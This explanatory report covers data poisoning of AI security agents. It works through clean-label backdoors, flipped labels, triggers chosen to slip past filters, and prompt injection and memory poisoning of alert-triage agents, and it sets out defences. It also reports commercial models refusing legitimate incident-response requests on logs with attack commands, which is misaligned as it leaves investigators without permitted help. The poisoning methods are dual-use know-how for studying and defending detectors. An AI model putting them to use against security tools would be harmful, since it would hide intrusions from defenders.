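# Data poisoning of AI security agents: missed attacks, false alarms and unsafe automated enforcement

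## How AI security agents use data and how their errors are counted

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that a system learns from, stores or relies on, so that it later makes wrong decisions. An AI security agent is a machine-learning or language-model system that detects, triages or responds to attacks on computers and networks, with or without human approval. It infers attacks from telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that computer systems record), which it compares with what it has learned or stored about earlier activity. Attackers produce some of this data by using the systems they attack, and with some effort they can gain access to more. If they corrupt the right part, the agent may miss their attack, overwhelm analysts with false alarms, or take an automatic action that causes damage itself.

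### From event to action

Most AI security agents work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. For example, an agent might handle a late-evening request for access to the organisation's live servers, made from an employee's account on a laptop the organisation has no record of.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company where attacks like this leave traces across several systems. The company has 200 people, 343 devices and 35 log sources, and Canale modelled it on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The study is useful here because, unlike most, it measures the whole chain and not just one part of it.

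In the first step, collection, the access system records the account, device, location, application and outcome. The format is fixed, and no learning has taken place yet. But some of the logged data comes from the visitor's side, including the browser's description of itself and, in other logs, file paths, command lines and the reasons people type when they ask for emergency access.

Detectors then score the record. The simplest use signatures, which are fixed patterns of known-bad behaviour. Canale used 29 of them. Other detectors compare new activity with a baseline, a stored model of normal behaviour. Canale's baselines learn what is usual for each person, device and service during a 12-hour warm-up, then flag pairs never seen together and volumes far from the mean. Between signatures and baselines are hand-written rules that have gained exceptions, which tell a detector to ignore specified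 activity. In Canale's tuned version, the software also learns the exceptions by recording which rules fire on which machines and accounts when nothing is wrong. New program files also go to a classifier that developers trained beforehand on large collections of malicious and harmless files.

Most signals mean little alone, so the next stage combines those that concern the same person or machine. The rule Canale favours keeps a risk *r* for each of them and updates it with every signal:

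r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), where w = s / (1 + f/10)

Here *s* is the detector's score and *f* is the number of times a day that its rule fires. For example, if the unfamiliar laptop scores 0.8 on a rule that fires six times a day, and the late hour scores 0.6 on a rule that fires twice, both signals have a weight of 0.5. If they arrive close together, the risk rises from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. If the laptop rule had fired thirty times a day, its weight would have been 0.2, the risk would have reached only 0.6, and there would have been no alert. The formula is fixed, but *f* comes from live activity that somebody could inflate. Canale showed this effect without an attacker causing it. Once the simulated company was installing 300 new harmless programs a day, the share of attacks through new malicious programs that this stage caught fell from 70%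 to 5%.

On a typical simulated day, 422,509 events became 4,732 signals and then 85 alerts. Only the alerts reach triage, where each is closed, passed to a person for review or escalated. In Canale's pipeline, a language model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and some context, such as who owns the laptop. It returns a verdict, a confidence and a list of the events it relied on. The model also draws on its training, which may include further training on past alerts. A deterministic policy, a set of fixed rules outside the model, limits what the model may decide or do. Canale's recommended policy sends every alert with a risk of 0.9 or more straight to analysts, and lets the model close the others only at a confidence of 0.9 or more. The late-night request has a risk of 0.75, so it goes to the model.

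Closing an alert is the dangerous verdict because a closed alert may get no further review. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents of five common designs on 1,247 alerts from one recorded four-day attack scenario. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. The paper's own design, in which separate agents challenge and then judge each proposed verdict, missed 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the minimum, since 18% were real attacks. These results may not hold elsewhere, because attacks would make up a much smaller share of a real queue and nearly all the attack alerts here came from two kinds of web scanning. Nobody had tampered with the data, but the way the agents handled missing evidence matters for poisoning. When their searches returned no records, four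 of the five common designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, treating the lack of evidence as a sign that the activity was harmless.

The last step is the enforcement action, an automatic change to a system, such as blocking an address, isolating a machine, deleting a file or changing a configuration. For the late-night request, it might mean suspending the account. Fixed sequences of steps, called playbooks, have traditionally determined this action, but an agent can now choose among them.

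### How far agents act alone in late 2026

In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at Dariel, points out that firewalls have always blocked traffic automatically, and that generative AI adds the ability to read context and choose an action. Slankamenac bases the degree of automation on the consequences of each action. Isolating one laptop needs little or no approval, steps that reach further or are hard to undo need a person involved, and some steps should be off limits to the agent.

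*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI security agents into four levels of autonomy: those that only make recommendations, those that assist a human operator, those that work independently but need approval at critical points, and those that act from start to finish with little or no human intervention. Across 274 papers, the survey found that defensive agents were less autonomous than offensive ones, often because a person must approve what the defensive agents do.

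Surveys of practice point the same way, though their questions differ and their figures are not directly comparable. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), from the security training organisation SANS Institute, reports that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers a separate survey of 536 practitioners (SANS, 2026). It reports that 39% use AI for automated incident response, and that 7% of those using AI call their deployment fully autonomous. The vendor Darktrace asked more directly how much authority AI is given. In its *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14% of security professionals let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% let it act only with human approval, and 13% let it only make recommendations. Chief information security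 officers were twice as likely as threat analysts to say that AI takes some actions independently (18% against 9%), and the analysts' answer is probably more accurate.

Products are advancing faster than these averages. Microsoft (2026) announced general availability of its Perception agents on 17 November, and says that the Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. Agents can start work before an analyst opens the alert. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026), customers set the conditions that start a playbook, and their teams must approve high-impact actions. The security company Blackpoint Cyber goes further with an agent that autonomously contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC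 Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026).

AI security agents usually investigate freely but act without approval only in narrow cases. Approval rules mostly apply to changes, and closing an alert changes nothing on any machine. An organisation can therefore require human approval for every blocked address and still let a model dismiss an attack without human review.

### Four places to corrupt the data

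An attacker can try to change the verdict on the late-night request by manipulating training data, stored knowledge, shared intelligence or live telemetry. These targets differ mainly in the access the attacker needs.

Developers build a model from training data, such as labelled files, network records and past alerts. To poison it, an attacker must get samples into the collection, for instance by submitting files to a public repository or running them where a vendor's product will collect them. Controlling the labels helps but isn't necessary, because clean-label poisoning uses correctly labelled samples. Many victims could not inspect the training data themselves. Crowley found that 38% of respondents use vendors' AI tools unmodified, 31% customise existing tools and 20% build their own.

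Stored knowledge is what a deployed agent accumulates: baselines, exceptions and, for language-model agents, memory of earlier cases. To shift a baseline, an attacker may need only an ordinary account on the network, because that account's activity helps define normal behaviour. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* noted that an attacker could teach self-learning detectors to accept illegitimate activity as normal. To plant an exception, the attacker needs either access to the settings or a way to make a rule fire on harmless activity until a tired analyst or an automatic tuner silences it. To poison memory, the attacker needs a channel through which the agent will record what the attacker wants it to keep. Shahriar and colleagues treat this as a separate capability, which an attacker may have without any access to the model.

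Shared intelligence consists of the lists of malicious addresses, file fingerprints and detection rules that organisations pass to one another. In Crowley's survey, 80% of respondents use threat intelligence in their operations. An attacker can poison this data without access to the victim, either by contributing to a source the victim trusts or by staging misleading activity where that source collects data.

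Live telemetry is the evidence about the event an agent is judging, and attackers need the least access to tamper with it. An outsider who sends a web request writes part of a log entry, and an intruder who runs a program chooses its name and command line. Deleting or forging whole records requires more access, usually control of a machine that writes or forwards them.

Evasion and prompt injection are related to poisoning but distinct from it. Evasion means changing an attack so that an uncorrupted detector misses it. For example, an attacker can pad a malicious file with extra bytes until a classifier scores it as harmless, without corrupting anything the classifier learned or stored. Canale tried this on MalConv, a neural network that reads files as raw bytes, and used full knowledge of the network to calculate the padding. Adding 10 kilobytes got 16.8% of the files past it. Prompt injection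 is text in a language model's input, written by an outsider, that steers the model's output. It can overlap with poisoning because the text may be in a current log entry or in a memory that the agent consults later.

In this report, "data poisoning" covers corrupted live evidence as well as corrupted training data, although many writers use the term only for the latter. A security agent relies on both, and a false record can produce the same wrong verdict as a bad training sample. This broader definition overlaps with evasion. For example, an intruder who gives a malicious program an innocent name is doing some of both. To tell them apart, it usually helps to ask whether the attacker changed the attack itself or what the agent takes as evidence about it.

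### Counting the errors

A yes/no detector has four possible outcomes for each event. An alarm on an attack is a true positive, and an attack that the system treats as harmless is a false negative. Harmless activity that the system treats as an attack is a false positive, and harmless activity that it leaves alone is a true negative. Three ratios follow from the counts:

- recall = true positives / all attacks
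- false-positive rate = false positives / all harmless events
- precision = true positives / all alarms

For a given stream of events, recall and the false-positive rate describe the detector. Precision also depends on how rare attacks are, so it can be low even when the other two measures look good. For example, if 20 of a million daily events are attacks, a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 would be expected to catch 18 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, which gives a precision of about 1.8%.

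| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attack events | 18 | 2 |
| 999,980 harmless events | about 1,000 | about 998,980 |

The analysts receive 18 real detections among roughly 1,000 false alarms. Precision is 18/1,018, or 1.8%.

The proportions are Axelsson's. The original example was an installation with a couple of dozen users, a million audit records a day and two intrusions that touch ten records each. Axelsson put the problem in terms of Bayes' theorem, with *I* for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm:

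P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(¬I)·P(A|¬I)]

P(I|A) is the precision, P(A|I) the recall and P(A|¬I) the false-positive rate. Since P(I) is only 0.00002, harmless records outnumber intrusive ones by about 50,000 to 1, and false alarms outnumber correct ones unless the false-positive rate is tiny. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, precision reaches 66%. Lowering recall to 0.7 reduces precision only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector. He did not expect faster computers to help, because they would produce more harmless records without producing more intrusions.

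Slankamenac suggests that a business might accept one or two wrong automatic actions in a hundred, which requires a precision of at least 98% at the moment of acting. The detector in the table has a precision of 1.8%, so the steps between detection and action have to raise it to at least 98%.

If an attacker corrupts the data and doubles the false-positive rate to 0.002, the queue grows from 1,018 alarms a day to 2,018 and precision falls to 0.9%. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%, but the analysts will quickly notice the extra alarms.

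A backdoor is a hidden rule planted in a model that changes its verdict only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Over thirty days, the same detector would process 600 attack events and catch 540. If a backdoor hid an attacker responsible for one of those 540 events, recall would fall from 0.900 to 0.898, the false-positive rate would not change, and the queue would have one fewer alarm that month. If the test data contained no trigger, measured recall would not change at all. Backdoors therefore need a separate measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended wrong output.

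An AI security agent's good track record is weaker evidence that it can be trusted than it seems. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos recommends closely reviewing an agent's decisions during its first 90 to 180 days. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an opinion piece from the vendor Exaforce, describes teams that give an agent more authority as its accurate conclusions accumulate. Both are sensible ways to catch ordinary mistakes, but they would miss a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

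Most teams don't measure errors closely enough to see even the ordinary mistakes. Bromiley found that 45% of practitioners measure their AI by time and cost savings and 37% track its precision, but only 25% track recall and 17% track the false-positive rate. Tracking precision without recall can be misleading. When Canale placed a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, behind the alert stage, false positives fell from 32.7 to 2.7 a day and precision rose from 0.57 to 0.88, but recall fell from 0.53 to 0.30 with no attacker interfering.

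The number of attacks left with no alert also matters more to a defender than the number of alerts wrongly closed, because several alerts can belong to the same attack and one surviving alert may be enough for an analyst to find it. In that experiment, the model closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack. By Canale's stricter count, 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected were left with no alert.

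### The alert budget

An alert budget is the number of false alarms that analysts have time to read each day. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, and drew on studies of operators in power stations and mills. These studies suggest that most people have stopped believing an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

Suppose analysts have a budget of ten alerts. The detector in the table raises about 1,000 false alarms, so if it gives analysts no way to rank its alerts, the ten they read will include, on average, 0.18 real detections. Their effective recall is then 0.9%, compared with 90% in the detector's specification, so a SOC can learn very little from a recall figure that ignores the budget.

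Canale therefore reports recall within the budget, which is the share of attacks found by working down the alerts from the highest score until false positives exceed ten a day. Signatures find 73% of the attacks with 4,640 false positives a day, but none within the budget. Combining signals with the weighting formula above finds 49% within the budget. Giving the formula tuned rules and letting risk spread between linked accounts and machines raises that to 71%.

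These results are best cases because the procedure uses the correct answers to pick each threshold. When Canale fixed the thresholds in advance, the better pipelines exceeded the budget in two to four of seven test runs. The simulated company also faces about 35 attacks a day, which is unrealistic for 200 people. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a hired team had played the attacker, the pipelines found only one alert within budget. The ranking of the methods is probably more trustworthy than their absolute scores.

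A budget for how many alerts people read makes the attacker's job easier. The attacker doesn't have to silence the detector, because an attack is also missed if its alert ranks below the last one anybody reads. The attacker can cause this by lowering that alert's score or by pushing enough harmless alerts above it. Canale's simulation gives some idea of the effect of noise alone. When the company grew tenfold in people and traffic, the share of attacks that one of the stronger pipelines found within the budget fell from 62% to 32%.

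## Poisoned training sets in malware and intrusion detectors

Malware and harmless software both change, so a classifier trained on last year's files gradually gets worse at judging this year's. Developers retrain it on newer files, many of which come from people they know nothing about, and this lets attackers add their own files to the training set.

### How outsiders' files reach the training set

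*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) described the data supply chain that much later work assumes. A security company needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs to train a good classifier. Harmless software is especially hard to cover, because it includes in-house tools, old versions of popular programs and the output of many different compilers. Companies therefore draw on threat feeds, which accept files from anyone and label each file using the verdicts of a pool of antivirus engines. An attacker may be able to get a file into the training set just by uploading it to a feed, without breaking into the company.

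Retraining can favour the attacker's files. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, model a company that uses a drift detector, a second model that measures how much a new file differs from the classifier's training data. Analysts inspect the files that differ most, because the classifier is most likely to be wrong about unfamiliar files, and the developers add them to the next training set. Attackers can therefore improve a file's chances of selection by making it unusual.

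Intrusion detectors learn from records of network traffic, and good labelled recordings are scarce. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a public hosting site, imitate the site of a genuine dataset, or bribe the people who label the data. Language models fine-tuned on past alerts face a similar risk.

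### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

The attacker picks samples, the defender trains on them, and the result determines how well the attacker has done. One optimisation therefore sits inside another:

choose P to minimise A(θ*), with P ⊆ F and |P| ≤ ε·|C ∪ P|

where θ* is the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over all (x, y) in C ∪ P

The second line describes the defender's ordinary training on the clean training set C and the attacker's poison P. Each sample has features x, such as a file's size and number of sections, and a label y. The detector f has adjustable parameters θ. The loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the detector's output f_θ(x) moves away from the label, and training finds θ*, the parameters with the lowest total penalty. The defender doesn't know which samples belong to P, so their penalties count the same as those of clean samples.

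The first line is the attacker's problem. A is the attacker's loss, measured on the trained detector. F contains the samples the attacker can produce, with the labels they would receive. The poison rate ε is the largest share of the training set that the attacker can supply.

For a backdoor, A has two parts:

A(θ*) = average of ℓ(f_θ*(x ⊕ t), benign) over malicious x + λ · average of ℓ(f_θ*(x), y) over ordinary (x, y)

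Here x ⊕ t is a malicious sample with the trigger t inserted. The first term is small when the detector classifies such samples as benign. The second term is small when the detector works normally on everything else, and λ sets the weight the attacker gives this term. Label flipping puts wrong labels into P. Targeted poisoning restricts the average in the first term to chosen malware and may need no trigger. Clean-label poisoning allows only correctly labeled samples in P.

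An exact solution would require retraining the detector for every candidate P, and attackers usually have neither C nor the detector, so they use shortcuts. Yang, Lie and Papernot, for instance, gave their simulated attacker 10% of the training data, which was enough to build a substitute model and use it to design a trigger.

### Flipped labels

The most direct method is to get malicious samples labelled "benign" into the training set. Without a particular target, the attacker has to poison many samples. In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) relabelled attack traffic as harmless and had to change between 15% and 80% of the labels, depending on the attack, before their detectors missed all of it. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) also poisoned a malware classifier without a target, using files that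 automatic tools had altered to fool other detectors. Before poisoning, the classifier caught only 62.4% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 10% of its training set poisoned, it caught between 59.6% and 63.8%, depending on the tool.

Wrong labels do far more damage when the samples resemble the malware the attacker plans to use. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) altered real Windows malware and used some of the altered files to poison a classifier's training data. Before poisoning, the classifier missed 26.1% of the altered files held back for testing. When altered files labelled "benign" made up 0.5% of the training data, it missed 92.8%. On the ordinary test set, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.996 before and after poisoning. These figures may not carry over to other detectors, because the classifier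 was trained on only 17 malware families and detected only 28% of the malware in a second collection.

The effect of the added files depended on their labels. When Košťál and Jureček added the same kind of files correctly labeled "malicious", the classifier became better at catching altered malware.

Attackers don't assign the training labels, so they need files that the labelling process will mislabel. Košťál and Jureček simulated this by assuming that another classifier supplied the labels and got some of them wrong. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 13 real antivirus engines. An engine often recognises malware by a few bytes, while a learned detector uses features of the whole file. The method scans altered copies of a file to find the bytes that an engine relies on, then overwrites them. The engine then labels the file harmless, although the features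 used by a learned detector barely change. Across the 13 engines, this flipped an average of 91% of malware labels.

The next step was to train eight detectors on the mislabelled files, using a collection of 241,070 Windows programs. A file counted as benign only if all 13 engines agreed. The attack aimed to make the detectors miss the unaltered versions of 30 malicious targets. With five poisoned copies per target, the detectors missed 54% of the targets on average, and with 100 copies they missed 97%. The average F1 score on clean data fell only slightly, from 97.43% to 97.37%.

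One hundred copies for each target amount to 0.06% of the training set, the poison rate the paper emphasises. But the experiment had 60 targets, 30 malicious programs made to look harmless and 30 harmless ones made to look malicious, so the poison came to 3.7% in total. In a separate test with the WannaCry ransomware as the only target, all eight detectors missed it at 0.06%, which supports the lower figure. However, the original WannaCry file would still match antivirus signatures, so the attack helps only where the learned detector makes the final decision.

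Yang, Wang and colleagues then tried six defences. Five were filters that removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, enough to remove all the poison if they had ranked it correctly. The sixth divided the training data among several models and combined their predictions. The attack's average success rate across both kinds of target fell only from 92.1% to between 82.1% and 86.7%. The filters look for samples that stand out, but the poisoned files are valid programs that resemble many others. The paper recommends limiting near-identical files, which would address the attack more directly because it depends on many copies. It also recommends extra checks on files from public sources and files on which engines disagree, but doesn't test any of these measures.

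### Protecting one malware family

Malware authors have little reason to help other people's malware evade detection, and poisoning with a narrow target is harder to notice. Kozák and Jureček describe two early experiments on simple detectors that used logistic regression. In one, Sasaki and colleagues got over 80% of a chosen kind of malware past the detector by poisoning 15% of the training set, with little effect on how the detector classified other files. Narisada and colleagues later reached 91% at the same poison rate, even though the defender discarded 15% of the training points as outliers. Few outsiders, however, could supply 15% of a large vendor's training data.

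*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) combined a narrow target with a backdoor. Its trigger works only together with traits that one author's malware already has, so it does little for other malware. According to Yang, Lie and Papernot, the method inserts code from harmless Android apps into the malware and leaves the malicious behaviour intact. A defender who tests a suspected trigger on a random sample of malware could easily conclude that it does nothing.

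### Clean-label backdoors

Severi and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not control the verdicts of several independent antivirus engines, so their attack works with correct labels. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and submits them to a threat feed, where the engines correctly label them benign. After retraining, the classifier treats the trigger as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker then adds the trigger to malware.

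A detector simple enough to calculate by hand shows why this works. Suppose it has learned from 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files. For each feature value, it computes

ratio = (malicious files with the value + 1) / (benign files with the value + 1)

The added 1s prevent division by zero. The detector multiplies the ratios for a file's values and labels the file malicious if the product is above 1.

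A piece of malware has two suspicious traits. It contains encrypted code, a trait found in 3,000 malicious and 200 benign training files, for a ratio of about 15. It can also record keystrokes, a trait found in 2,000 malicious and 200 benign files, for a ratio of about 10. The product of the ratios is about 150, so the detector catches the malware. The attacker could add an odd value *v* to the file's header, but no training file contains *v*, so its ratio is 1/1 and the product stays the same.

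Now suppose that 200 of the benign files, or 1% of the training set, come from the attacker. They are ordinary harmless programs except that each has *v* in its header. The ratio for *v* falls to 1/201. Malware with *v* now scores about 0.7 and passes as benign, although the detector gives the encrypted code and the keystroke recording as much weight as before. Files without *v* get almost the same scores, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem.

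If 20 malicious training files had already contained *v*, its ratio would be 21/201. The malware would score about 16, so the detector would still catch it. Attackers therefore want a value that is rare in malware, and they need more poisoned files when the other signs that the file is malicious are stronger.

Real classifiers combine features in more complicated ways, but the same imbalance affects them. According to Severi and colleagues, the poisoned samples form a dense patch among the possible feature values, and training moves the boundary between malicious and benign to accommodate it. The researchers chose the features for a trigger using SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its features according to how far each pushed the verdict toward malicious or benign. The attack worked on classifiers for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps.

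Rare values also make the poisoned files easy to find. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for the attacker in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*. They kept the trigger's features fixed, varied only the values, and poisoned 1% of the training set. They trained two classifiers, both gradient-boosted decision trees, one on 120,000 samples of EMBER 2018, a standard collection of features from Windows programs, and the other on 208,000 samples of its 2024 successor. They then searched the training data for the poison using Isolation Forest, a filter that looks for samples that are easy to separate from the rest.

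| Trigger values | Attack success, 2018 data | Poison found, 2018 data | Attack success, 2024 data | Poison found, 2024 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest in the data | 97.9% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| At the 95th percentile | 93.7% | 6.3% | 92.7% | 29.1% |
| Low influence, often found together | 79.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Typical of benign programs | 42.7% | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

Clean accuracy was between 97.7% and 98.8% in all these tests. The success rates describe a classifier trained with all the poison in place, so the first row overstates the threat to anyone who runs the filter. Triggers with less extreme values are the bigger problem, since they worked nearly as well and most of their poison got past the filter. Even when filtering works, it would discard legitimate files too, because Utomo and colleagues set Isolation Forest to treat 2% of the samples as anomalies when only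 1% were poisoned. The developers would then have to retrain on what remained.

Success also depended on which harmless programs were poisoned. The table gives results for programs that already resembled malware. When Utomo and colleagues picked programs at random, the success rate with the rarest values dropped to 77.7% on the 2018 data and 15.7% on the 2024 data.

A drift detector gives the attacker a second obstacle. In the experiments by Yang, Lie and Papernot, malware had to be classified as benign and stay out of the 500 most drifted files, which analysts would inspect. Against the classifier alone, 100 poisoned files were enough for a 100% success rate on Bodmas, a collection of Windows programs. But the same trigger fooled an unpoisoned classifier just as often, so the attack in that case was evasion. Poisoning helped more when the attacker could change less. With the smallest trigger,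 it raised success from 77.7% to 85.5% on Windows programs and from 72.1% to 87.8% on Android apps.

With a drift detector, adding more poison sometimes reduced the attack's overall success rate. This happened with detectors built on an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file to a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the file from them. To reconstruct files accurately, the network must give different files different numbers. Space near the centre of the benign files is limited, so as the poison accumulated, training pushed files with the trigger further out, where they looked unusual enough for an analyst to check. This defence takes a lot of human work, because inspecting 500 files meant checking 8% of the month's Windows programs in this test. A vendor that receives millions of files couldn't inspect anything close to that share.

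### Backdoors in network detectors

Intrusion detectors often classify flows, which are summaries of an exchange between two machines that can include its duration, the number of packets per second and the gaps between packets. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a neural network trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 features per flow. They report that the backdoors were effective when 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000, was poisoned.

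That figure depends on the attack and on the feature used as the trigger. For brute-force attacks, the success rate was 28% at a poison rate of 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%. Timing features, such as the total gap between packets, were the strongest triggers. Packet rates needed more poison when used alone, but a trigger that combined two of them had a success rate close to 100% even at the lowest poison rates tested. In a test with two timing features, accuracy on clean data stayed at about 97%.

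Chathoth and Lee gave the attacker less control. The defender's software computes flow features from raw packets, so the attacker could only add packets to harmless traffic, and that traffic's label stayed correct. In most tests, the poisoned traffic came from one device. With 2% of the training data poisoned, 97% of ICMP flooding attacks that carried the trigger passed as harmless, as did 82% of TCP SYN flooding attacks. The figure for the Mirai botnet was only 39%. In a comparison of several network designs, accuracy on traffic without the trigger was at least 99%.

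### Finding and removing a backdoor after training

Spelter and colleagues look for the trigger by testing one feature at a time. For each feature *i*, they search for the smallest change δ that makes the detector accept most attacks:

minimise |δ| so that the share of attack samples classed as benign, after changing feature *i* by δ, is at least τ

The threshold τ might be 0.8. An unpoisoned detector also has features that can change its verdict, so this search isn't enough to identify poisoning. When Spelter and colleagues poisoned the backward packet rate, the search ranked that feature only 21st.

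The method therefore compares the suspect detector with a distilled baseline, a second network of the same design that learns normal behaviour from a small set of trusted data. It runs the search on both networks and flags the features whose results differ most. This moved the backward packet rate to first place. A poisoned flow duration also came first, with a score of 1.07 against 0.67 for the next feature. But when the poison was in the total gap between backward packets, that feature came second, so a defender would have started with the wrong one. The method requires trusted data, a second round of training, and a search through every feature in both networks. It could also miss a trigger whose effect depends on several features at once.

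A defender who has identified the trigger can delete the matching samples and retrain, if the original training data is still available. Pruning is an alternative that doesn't need it. The defender finds the neurons that respond most to the trigger, sets their weights to zero, and then trains the network briefly on clean data that it hasn't seen before. Spelter and colleagues measured the effect on the brute-force backdoor:

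| Poison rate | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

Pruning usually works here, but at a poison rate of 0.005%, a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. So a defender would need to retest the pruned network with the trigger that the search found.

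Høyheim and colleagues look for backdoors without trusted data by following active paths. In many neural networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive. Only some neurons are active for a given sample, and the active paths are the chains of weights that run through them. Along these paths the network behaves like a weighted sum, so the method can calculate how much each feature contributed to the verdict. It then groups samples with similar contributions and compares each group with the largest one. A backdoor should produce a separate group in which one or two features dominate.

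Høyheim and colleagues poisoned a dataset of 1.9 million network flows. Each flow's highest time-to-live value, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel, was originally between 62 and 64. They set it to 66 in 1% of the flows, as a trigger, and relabelled the malicious ones among these as benign. The detector trained on this data correctly classified 91.3% of malicious flows without the trigger and 5.2% with it. Nearly all the triggered flows that it judged benign fell into a single group. Removing the weights that carried the time-to-live feature along that group's usual paths through the detector raised detection of triggered attacks to 90.9% without retraining.

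The method works only if the network has suitable neurons and the data contains enough triggered samples to form a group. One percent was enough here, but at the lowest rate that Spelter and colleagues highlight, a dataset of this size would contain about 19 triggered samples. An analyst also has to decide whether a dominant feature is a backdoor or a legitimate pattern that the network relies on too heavily. Subtler triggers may not form a separate group. When Chathoth and Lee tried activation clustering, a related method that uses only the network's last hidden layer, it spread their triggered attacks across the groups.

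Most of these defences require access to the training data or the model's internals, so the many buyers who use vendors' tools unmodified cannot apply them.

### What real attackers control

Many of these experiments let the attacker directly change feature values or labels. A real attacker has to submit a file or send packets, and someone else's software then computes the features and assigns the label.

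For files, the difference in control over features seems manageable. Utomo and colleagues changed numbers in a table without building the programs, but they used only the 17 to 19 features, out of more than 2,000, that previous work considered safe to change. Severi and colleagues had already built a tool that writes triggers into Windows programs without breaking them. Network flows are harder because their features depend on one another. For instance, longer gaps between packets also change the duration and the packet rate. Chathoth and Lee worked with real packets and got less consistent results, even with a poison rate 2,000 times the 0.001% that Spelter and colleagues highlight. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but 0.001% is probably too optimistic for an attacker who can only send traffic.

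It is less clear whether attackers can control labels. Yang, Wang and colleagues showed that attackers can flip the verdicts of 13 engines at once, which weakens the assumption that labels are beyond their reach. They also submitted 30 altered malware files to VirusTotal, a scanning service with more than 70 engines. The average number of engines detecting each file fell from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still far too many for a benign label. Using flipped labels to hide malware therefore remains unproven against the full service, though clean-label backdoors don't need flipped labels. The reverse attack worked on harmless programs, which went from no detections to an average of 25.9. Dataset builders commonly label a file malicious at around ten.

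Scale might also protect large vendors, though perhaps less than poison rates suggest. At a rate of 1%, an attacker would need a million files to poison a training set of 100 million, but the number needed may not grow with the training set. In the worked example, the same 200 files would be just as effective in a training set a hundred times larger, provided that the malware in it still never contained *v*. A larger training set is more likely to contain some malware with any given value, which helps the defender, but an attacker can look for a rarer value.

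## Poisoned fine-tuning of language models that triage alerts

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of one task. For triage, the examples are usually past alerts with the verdicts analysts gave them. An attacker who corrupts those verdicts can teach the model to dismiss attacks. A security team that downloads a model someone else fine-tuned may never see the examples used to train it.

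### Why security teams use small local models

General-purpose models are not very good at triage without extra training. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 388,336 Windows detections that analysts had labelled. It classified 82.6% of a later week's detections correctly. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored 65.8% on a sample of 1,000, and Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 66.6%. Stronger models have come out since, but they too lack an organisation's own record of which alerts turned out to be harmless.

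Alerts also contain user names, internal addresses and commands that many organisations don't want to send to an outside company. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, let them keep this data on their own machines. They can also be used when commercial models refuse requests. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), this happened when Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models and datasets, investigated a break-in in July 2026. Commercial models blocked some of the investigators' requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers.

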